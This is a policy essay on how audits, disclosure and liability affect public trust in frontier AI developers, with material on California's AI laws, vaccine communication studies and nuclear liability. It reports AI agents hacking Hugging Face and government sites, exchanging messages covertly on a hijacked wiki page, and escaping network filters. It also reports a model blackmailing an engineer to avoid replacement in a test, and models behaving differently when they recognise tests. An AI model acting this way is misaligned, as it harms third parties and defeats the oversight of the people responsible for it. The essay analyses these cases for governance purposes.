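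California passed two laws on AI auditors' qualifications in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for approving "independent verification organisations", which must have suitable expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

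An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The final law has a state agency convene working groups instead, and developers may still have a lot of influence in them. OpenAI supported both laws, while a trade association for software companies opposed them because it feared California would have its own separate standards.

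A register can keep out obvious frauds, but Gujarat's dishonest auditors were all certified. California would gain more if it also stopped developers from choosing their auditors. A newer bill there, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. This should improve auditors' access, but auditors who work inside a company for years can come to share its outlook, so who employs them matters even more.

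Other governments are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI has endorsed, would require third-party safety reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks both truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. Without such records, an auditor arriving a year later must rely on what the developer chose to keep.

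### How dependence makes oversight backfire

The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms. It argues that accountants risk their reputation when they approve a company's books, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, although the partners who handled the account depended on it much more.

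The threat of losing a licence may be even weaker in AI, because there are so few developers to audit. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that each pay the same fee. If it writes an honest but damaging report, it loses that client and keeps *n* − 1. If it writes a false report, it keeps the client unless someone rechecks its work, in which case it loses its licence and every client. With a chance *p* of a recheck, it can expect to keep (1 − *p*)*n* clients by lying. Honesty pays only if

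*n* − 1 > (1 − *p*)*n*, or *n* > 1/*p*.

At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, honesty would pay only if the auditor had more than five clients. A firm that specialises in frontier AI might have only three, so the chance of a recheck would have to be above one in three. Real auditors also care about the truth and don't lose a client over every criticism. Still, the calculation shows why random assignment is valuable. If auditors can't lose a client by reporting honestly, a small chance of a recheck is enough to make honesty pay.

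An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer for access. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model or invite someone else. Evaluators know they are useful only if they can see the models, so they may soften their wording even without a threat. They might, without being dishonest, call a result "concerning" when they would otherwise have advised against release.

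Evaluators may also need the developer's products. METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for them (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). This payment gives people who already distrust OpenAI an obvious reason to doubt the investigation, though it doesn't mean that METR went easy on the company. Oversight of this kind can therefore lower trust even if the work is excellent.

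The opposite failure is probably more dangerous. If independent experts approved a model after only a few days of examining it, their approval could reassure people without making the model any safer. If the model later caused serious harm, people might also stop believing the experts, making it harder for them to warn the public about future dangers.

Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules deals with part of this problem. As the California committee quotes it, evaluators would see an unredacted version of the developer's risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review that includes any points of disagreement. The developer generally could not restrict what they published, except to protect confidential information. These are good terms on access and publication, but developers would still hire their own evaluators, who must have no "financial interest in the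 developer". If that phrase doesn't cover fees, an evaluator could meet the condition and still depend on one developer for most of its income.

### Do audits and labels raise trust in AI?

There is little experimental evidence on this question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12% used survey experiments. Existing experiments on labels mostly concern AI products rather than the companies that build frontier models.

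*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), found that a certification label increased both people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. The study drew on interviews with 12 people and a survey of another 302. The label eased concerns about privacy and data protection more easily than concerns about how well the AI worked. That is a problem for frontier AI safety, which is largely about what a model can do and whether it behaves reliably.

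Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found less support for labels in *In Seal We Trust?*. Their seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but they increased trust among participants who trusted the issuing institution. A seal can pass on people's existing trust in its issuer, but it does little without that trust. This fits the finding that a consumer group's leaflet did not persuade people who disliked GM food.

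Both studies asked people about AI systems they did not depend on, so the effects might be larger or smaller in real life. Neither shows which parts of independence the public cares about. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same audit of a frontier model to everyone and randomly varying who appointed the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor could block the release. If people ignored who paid, governments would have to insist on independent funding to keep audits accurate, because the public would not demand it.

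### Could Gujarat's reform work for AI?

The reform worked in Gujarat partly because a second inspector could repeat a measurement. Auditors and colleges used the same methods, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. A second evaluator can also rerun a test on an AI model, so spot checks could catch an evaluator who invented or distorted a result, but they could not show that the test measures danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very difficult. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

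Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. Some AI models pose a similar problem because they can recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Unannounced visits would help with the company's behaviour but not necessarily with the model's, so evaluators would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Getting those records requires much deeper access than taking a wastewater sample.

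Random assignment looks easier to copy. Governments could charge developers a levy, put it in a common fund, and pick each developer's evaluator at random from an approved list. The list would be short, but even a random pick from four names would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators need time to understand how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. A term of two or three years might be reasonable for AI, with a second evaluator repeating some of the tests.

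There is still little evidence from AI itself. METR's work with Anthropic suggests that close access can produce findings that are uncomfortable for the developer, but Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a developer with more to hide might not have. Mandatory audits in Illinois will be more informative because reluctant companies will have to take part.

Finally, credible oversight requires a regulator that acts on what auditors find. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. In Illinois, a large developer might fear the publicity from a bad audit, but a $1 million fine would barely affect it.

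## When does disclosure build trust, and when does it backfire?

Disclosure is easier to require than an outside audit, because the developer only has to publish what it already knows. Many people also expect openness to earn trust, and research on governments suggests that on average it does, slightly.

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 49 studies of how transparency affects citizens' trust in government. It found a positive average effect of 0.13 "points", a unit its summary does not define. The effect is as weak as the link between trust and acceptance in studies of nuclear power if the figure is a correlation, and about half as strong as that link if it is a difference in standard deviations. The effect was smaller when governments published the information online and when the information was about how they make decisions. AI developers also publish their safety documents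 online, and many of these describe how the company decides whether to release a model.

Even this average may be too high. In a thesis reviewing this research, Ripamonti notes that many studies measure transparency and trust from the same source. Someone who likes the government may call it both open and honest, however open it really is. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more ambiguous.

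Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen ran three such experiments for *Transparency and trust* and concluded that transparency is merely a "hygiene factor". The term comes from research on job satisfaction, where clean toilets, for example, prevent complaints but don't make people love their job. Similarly, openness does not make people trust a public body more, but they may trust it less if its openness disappoints them.

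Another online experiment, *Transparency and Trust in Government*, is slightly more encouraging. Among people who knew little about the subject, those inclined to distrust the government thought better of its intentions when it disclosed a lot. Many Americans distrust AI's leaders without knowing much about them, so developers might gain some trust by being open with this group.

People don't seem to trust government more just because they know they can inspect its records. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) tested this by telling American adults about either the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, or open government data. Their trust in government agencies did not rise, and if anything it fell slightly. A developer therefore probably can't earn much trust just by publishing a long document that hardly anyone reads.

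### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

What an organisation discloses matters too. In experiments reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague or open descriptions of a vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

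Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks seems to have made people only slightly less willing to take it. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes disclosing drawbacks, such as being less effective than a flu vaccine, as "barely more damaging" than calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective".

Balanced information can also build trust among sceptics. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a 2021 trial in which British adults read either a persuasive message about COVID vaccines or a balanced account of the evidence. People found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results.

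These findings may not fully apply to AI companies. A health authority that admits a vaccine's drawbacks is usually describing someone else's product, while a developer is describing its own, so readers have more reason to wonder what the developer has left out.

### Warning people before things go wrong

Stedtnitz and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty early helps later. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 people in Britain an estimate of how safe or how effective a hypothetical vaccine was. Some saw a single figure, and others also saw the range in which the true figure probably lay. Later in the survey, everyone in the comparison learned that the true figure was at the worst end of that range. For example, the rate of serious side effects was 6 in 10,000 instead of the estimated 2.

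Seeing a range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine at first. The only clear drawback was that perceived safety fell by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers also explained why they could not give an exact figure. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. The difference in perceived safety was similar but not quite statistically significant.

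The benefit was limited, partly because the bad news lowered willingness by only 0.14 points on average. The participants were also unusually keen on vaccines, and a more hesitant group might have reacted worse to the range.

Exaggerating uncertainty can backfire. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Some read an older official US web page that said vaccines do not cause autism, while others read its 2025 replacement, which said a link could not be ruled out. People who read the newer page trusted the health authority less and were less willing to get vaccinated.

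AI developers have a harder task, because they often can't rule out a danger or reliably quantify it. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite reviews in which people reacted worst to uncertainty caused by expert disagreement, and in which vague words reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. Experts disagree deeply about the dangers of frontier AI, and developers mostly describe those dangers in words.

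Early warnings could also make people too calm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The warning was honest, but it may lead people to take the next incident calmly even if it is worse. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "We have become numb to all this." Calm makes sense when a vaccine is slightly worse than people hoped, because it is usually still worth taking, but it makes less sense when a developer keeps losing control of its models.

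### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each and earned more for guessing their value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator.

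Estimators guessed the value of jars that held $18.16 on average. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate. In two other groups, they paid advisers more when the estimator guessed high, and estimators in only one of these groups learned of this arrangement. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Exaggeration above their own private estimate |
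|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators would have had to subtract about $4 more from the advice to do as well as they would have without the disclosure, but people generally discounted it too little.

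Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect estimators to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once disclosure has warned the estimators. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain et al., 2011), examined both mechanisms.

Real advisers have reputations to protect, which might keep them honest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment with coin jars. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some other experiments found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

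Competition probably offers less protection in AI than in financial advice. Someone who buys a bad share on an adviser's recommendation eventually finds out, but a chatbot subscriber can't tell from using a model whether its developer played down a catastrophic risk.

The closest parallel to the coin experiment is a developer that publishes a frank list of a model's dangers and then feels freer to release the model because it has warned everyone. No experiment has tested whether developers react this way. If they do, a law that only requires disclosure could make them less careful. Adding a minimum standard to the law would limit the damage.

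### What can a distrustful reader check?

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had some unflattering findings. In one test, the model read fictional emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails said the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The card also included Apollo's advice against releasing an early version.

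Findings this embarrassing are fairly credible, but a reader who distrusts Anthropic can check only some of what matters:

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Does the released model behave this way? | Mostly, because Anthropic later published code for similar tests |
| Was Apollo right about the early version? | No, because the public never had access to it |
| Did later training fix the problem, or teach the model to recognise tests? | Only in part |
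| Did Anthropic leave out worse results? | No |

Economists argue that a company's silence should reveal that it has something bad to hide. Suppose each developer knows how dangerous its model is and can prove it. The developer with the safest model will publish its result. Readers then assume that the silent developers' models are worse, so the developer with the next safest model publishes too, and so on until only the developer with the most dangerous model is silent. But this works only if readers know that every developer has a result. Otherwise, a developer may be silent because it never ran the test.

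Readers can learn more from a developer's silence when an independent transparency index scores every developer on the same questions. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index changed some of its questions and companies between those years, so the drop doesn't prove that developers became more secretive.

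Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports a broader count from August 2026, covering 1,002 large American companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Of these, 498 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI issues. Only Salesforce covered all nine, although OpenAI and Anthropic were also on the list. Some of the issues, such as staff training and investment in local communities, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

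These scores mostly measure whether a company has published something, so a developer can score well by openly describing poor safeguards. They help find gaps but are weak evidence of safety.

### California's disclosure law

SB 53 makes some disclosure compulsory. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law sends some of the most sensitive information only to the state:

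| Information | What the public gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The framework, with some redactions | The published version |
| Serious incidents | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A report, usually within 15 days |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Nothing | A regular summary, by default every three months |

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify their claims. To improve this verification, they think California must become better able to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

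*Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Readers are better off knowing this, but they can't tell from it how much to discount the analysis, if at all.

SB 53's first big test went badly. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly defines a serious incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it leaves out many near misses. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power study near misses closely because they reveal weaknesses before anyone dies.

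Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after technology companies lobbied them. People who already suspect developers of writing their own rules can cite this as evidence.

A legal duty to keep published promises may also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations and a separate Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. The separation makes sense because a company would make fewer ambitious promises if each one risked a fine, but it probably also makes those promises harder for the state to enforce.

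Disclosure laws can still improve conduct without raising trust. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018) combined 56 studies and found that transparency reduces government corruption, though only slightly. The effect was larger for transparency about public money than for freedom of information laws. Perhaps this is because outsiders can add up a budget and notice missing money. They would find it harder to check a safety framework, which contains few figures they can verify.

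### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI disclosed a lot about the Hugging Face hack that reflected badly on the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It also described its two-week training pause and new monitoring that would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models had hacked four other services, which it does not name.

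OpenAI's agents had also taken over a page on a German wiki to exchange messages, and the company withheld this for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face hack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The delay seems likely to have reduced the credit OpenAI received for its earlier candour, because readers learned that the company could describe one incident in detail while staying silent about another.

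OpenAI had used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, but *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* points out that the company did not disclose how it had altered them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the hack reveals a problem with OpenAI's ordinary models or mainly with these altered ones.

In September, OpenAI disclosed another failure within about a week. An agent in training had found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). This kind of disclosure is unusually useful because it identifies the failed assumption, so other developers can check whether they rely on it too.

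The same week showed why outside investigators matter. OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon reports that Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the reported attempt, and the department found no evidence of impact. If OpenAI had been the only source, the public would not have known to ask about it.

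It is unclear whether these disclosures raised or lowered trust in OpenAI, because no survey separates their effect from that of the incidents. Mowshowitz's reaction to an earlier set of problems resembles the vaccine findings. He thought OpenAI did well to pause internal use of a model and describe the problems in detail, but also that the problems showed its models were fundamentally misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He is an expert reader, though, and most people probably saw only headlines about a hack.

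Candour may also put a developer at a disadvantage. An outside expert told Scientific American that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI. If so, the public could easily mistake the most honest developer for the most dangerous one. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce this problem, if someone can detect when developers fail to report.

### Employees who speak up

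Employees often know what a developer has left out of its disclosures. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have no protection under the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

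A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

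OpenAI's account may be right, since even a company that values safety has to protect some secrets. But the former employees also argued that firing them would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is right, because the remaining staff can't easily check the reasons for the firings either.

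A small increase in employees' fear of reporting a failure could change whether a developer admits it. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden failure and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. The developer in the earlier example, which cares only about its own losses, admitted a failure when the chance of discovery was above 20%, so this drop could lead it to hide the failure instead.

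SB 53 also does little for employees who want to talk to independent researchers or journalists, because it protects reports to officials and within the company. This is reasonable if the officials are competent and act on what they hear. Otherwise, the public may never learn of the problem.

### Who needs to see what?

A competent overseer needs complete incident logs, failed tests and access to unreleased models. Making all of this public could help attackers and competitors, and few people could interpret it. The public mostly needs to know whether someone competent has reviewed it, what they concluded and what they did about it.

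Vaccines show how the two kinds of disclosure can support each other. Regulators examine detailed trial data, and the public gets a few figures on benefits and side effects. A sceptic cannot rerun the trial, but knows that someone besides the manufacturer has seen the results. The rate of a side effect also means roughly the same thing to the regulator and the patient.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. California receives some information that the public does not, but it can't demand access to a model as a drug regulator can demand trial data, and the US government keeps its own testing framework secret. Developers also have no agreed measure of danger as simple as 6 in 10,000. If they disclosed more to the public, it would therefore probably help expert critics more than it would reassure ordinary readers.

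Incidents may be easier to disclose well than test results. A regulator could require reports of near misses and keep a public register of when each one happened, when the developer told officials and when it told the public. Security details could stay confidential. Readers without technical knowledge could tell from the dates if a company had waited weeks to disclose an incident.

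## Do liability and compensation make a risk more acceptable?

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it causes, which disclosing its failures does not. In Anthropic's survey, Americans chose liability more often than any other remedy.

Liability could make AI safety governance more legitimate in three ways. It gives a company a financial reason to be careful, and it compensates people who never agreed to the risk. It also lets a company back its safety claims with money, because a promise to pay for accidents costs more if accidents are likely.

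For example, suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that would require $50 billion in compensation, and a reckless one has a 2% chance. A promise to pay regardless of fault costs the careful developer $50 million a year on average and the reckless one $1 billion. If the promise brings in $200 million of extra business a year, only the careful developer gains by making it. But a reckless developer may underestimate its own risk and make the promise too. A delay in training is a weaker signal of care because it may cost both developers about the same.

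Whether liability makes a risk more acceptable depends largely on what victims have to prove. Negligence law requires them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, although in a product case victims usually still have to show that the product was defective. A court can also order a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit may reveal what a system card left out. But many cases settle before the public sees much of this evidence.

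### Two bargains that limited liability

Governments have sometimes limited an industry's liability in return for guaranteed compensation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for American nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act covers the public's claims after an accident, and its cap on liability helped attract private investment. Congress made a similar arrangement for childhood vaccines in 1986, after parents had sued makers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain damage and several companies had stopped making it.

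| | Price-Anderson Act | Vaccine injury programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays victims | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners together | A fund that draws on a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents |
| What victims must show | That the accident harmed them, and sometimes that someone was at fault | A listed injury within a set time, or that the vaccine caused the injury |
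| Main limit on payment | About $16 billion per accident | $250,000 for a death, and the same for pain and suffering |
| What it shields companies from | Claims above the limit | Most lawsuits, including any claim that the vaccine's design was defective |

Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, which gives owners a reason to care about each other's safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts these contributions at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, or about $2.3 billion a year from all 95 reactors, so collecting the whole pool could take six or seven years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the liability limit, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

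No accident has yet required money from the shared pool. The largest set of claims followed Three Mile Island and cost about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the first layer of insurance was enough. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for another 40 years (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

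The vaccine programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. It usually pays the lawyers of losing claimants too, if their claims were reasonable. Special officials of a federal court hear the cases without a jury. A claimant who dislikes the result can still sue, but a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars suits over the vaccine's design.

### The shield as evidence of danger

Critics of both laws ask why a safe product would need protection from lawsuits. In 1977 a federal judge struck down the nuclear cap, partly because the cap seemed to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling the next year, noting that the plant's owner would still suffer perhaps the largest loss in an accident. Other critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters reply that victims might otherwise wait longer for compensation or never get it (Congressional Research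 Service (2018)).

Vaccine critics have put even more emphasis on the liability shield. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, has long argued that companies have little reason to make vaccines safe if nobody can sue them. The Supreme Court's 2011 ruling contains the legal phrase "unavoidably unsafe", which describes useful products that carry some risk even when companies make them properly. Other critics quote the phrase as if the Court had declared vaccines dangerous.

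A company's desire for protection from lawsuits is weak evidence that its product is dangerous, since a safe product can attract ruinous lawsuits too. Parents blamed the whooping cough vaccine for injuries, for example, and later research traced several of them to a genetic form of epilepsy. The critics have a stronger point about incentives, which is that if a company can't lose a lawsuit, something else has to keep it careful, such as a regulator that can withdraw the product.

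No study seems to isolate the effect of either shield on trust. Most American parents kept vaccinating their children for decades after 1986, so a shield can coexist with wide acceptance. But probably few of them knew about it, and it might do more harm to trust once a campaign draws attention to it.

A liability shield is hardest to defend when it comes with little compensation for injured people. Claims of injury from COVID vaccines go to a separate federal programme, which by 2025 had paid only a few dozen of more than 10,000 claims. Many of the rejected claims may have been unfounded or late, but people who were already suspicious could easily conclude that the government was protecting the manufacturers.

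### Paying people to accept a risk

Offering people money before anything has gone wrong can make them less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community that was a candidate for a nuclear waste site. According to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013), they went door to door and found that residents generally thought a site could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. They published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

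Of 305 residents, 50.8% said they would accept the site. When economists asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, the share fell to 24.6%. In another survey of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer, up to $8,700 per person, made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

In *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, Frey (1997) explains such results as crowding out, in which a payment weakens people's own motivation to do something. Residents who would have accepted the site as a civic duty may not have wanted to accept it for money. The offer could also have looked like a bribe or made the site seem more dangerous than they had thought.

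The study is limited because the residents were answering hypothetical questions, and some may have changed their answer to show that they disliked the idea of payment. Real offers have sometimes worked. In 2005 the South Korean government offered about $300 million to whichever community would host a storage site for less radioactive nuclear waste. Four places held votes, and Gyeongju won with almost 90% in favour.

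The form of compensation matters too. In 2002 Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber reported that people prefer public goods to cash as compensation for a public harm. A park, for example, seems less like a bribe than a cheque does, and it benefits everyone who lives with the risk.

The Swiss finding has little bearing on paying victims after an accident, because nobody offers that money in exchange for consent. It is more relevant to developers that might offer the public a share of AI's profits to reduce opposition. People who already expect a developer to act selfishly would be especially likely to see such an offer as a bribe.

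Having to pay for harm can also change the behavior of those who cause it. The economist Bolle recounts an experiment in which Israeli nurseries began fining parents who collected their children late, and parents came even later. They may have felt that the fine bought the extra time. A developer could similarly treat damages as the price of taking a risk. That would be acceptable if the damages covered the whole harm, but in a catastrophe they would not.

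### Why liability is weak for catastrophes

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. But if the developer can pay only $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected bill is $50 million, or 5% of the expected loss. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be well worth buying for society, but a developer that cared only about money would have no reason to buy it, because it would expect to end up $150 million worse off.

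Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court might order. Even a very rich developer has this problem. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of its share filing. Even if it could spend all of that on damages, its expected bill in the example would be $131 million, which is too little for the safeguard to pay for itself. And if the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

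Raising the limit on liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima plant had to pay, but compensation came to several times the size of the pool that covers nuclear accidents in the United States, and the government had to rescue the company.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, explains how compulsory insurance can help. If insurers charge riskier companies more, a company pays for its expected accidents through yearly premiums, before any accident happens. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay. There is some evidence that this works for smaller harms. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to carry insurance, about 6% of them left the industry. Those that left tended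 to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear bargain for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, so that insurers would face fewer overlapping claims. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to buy insurance. A cap of $100 billion would double the developer's expected bill in the example to $100 million, which is still only a tenth of the expected loss. Insurers also might not offer $100 billion of cover. The whole American nuclear pool would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss.

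The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that resemble a catastrophe. In one example, a developer's assets leave $950 million of expected harm uncovered. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, a $9.5 billion penalty for that accident would make up the difference. The developer could afford the penalty and would have to pay it while there was still time to improve.

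*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that courts and juries would have to estimate how closely a small accident is related to an uninsurable one. A penalty of $9.5 billion would also give a developer a strong reason to hide a near miss. The paper itself proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Governments, like developers, would be unable to pay compensation after an existential catastrophe, but the charge could still make recklessness expensive beforehand.

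### The lawsuits of 2026

The leading lawsuits over AI concern harms on a much smaller scale, mostly to people who used ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They say OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards and said its priority was to avoid making a hard moment worse.

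The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge has since brought together about a dozen such cases so that they can share evidence. In August 2026 the court was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so a verdict may be a long way off.

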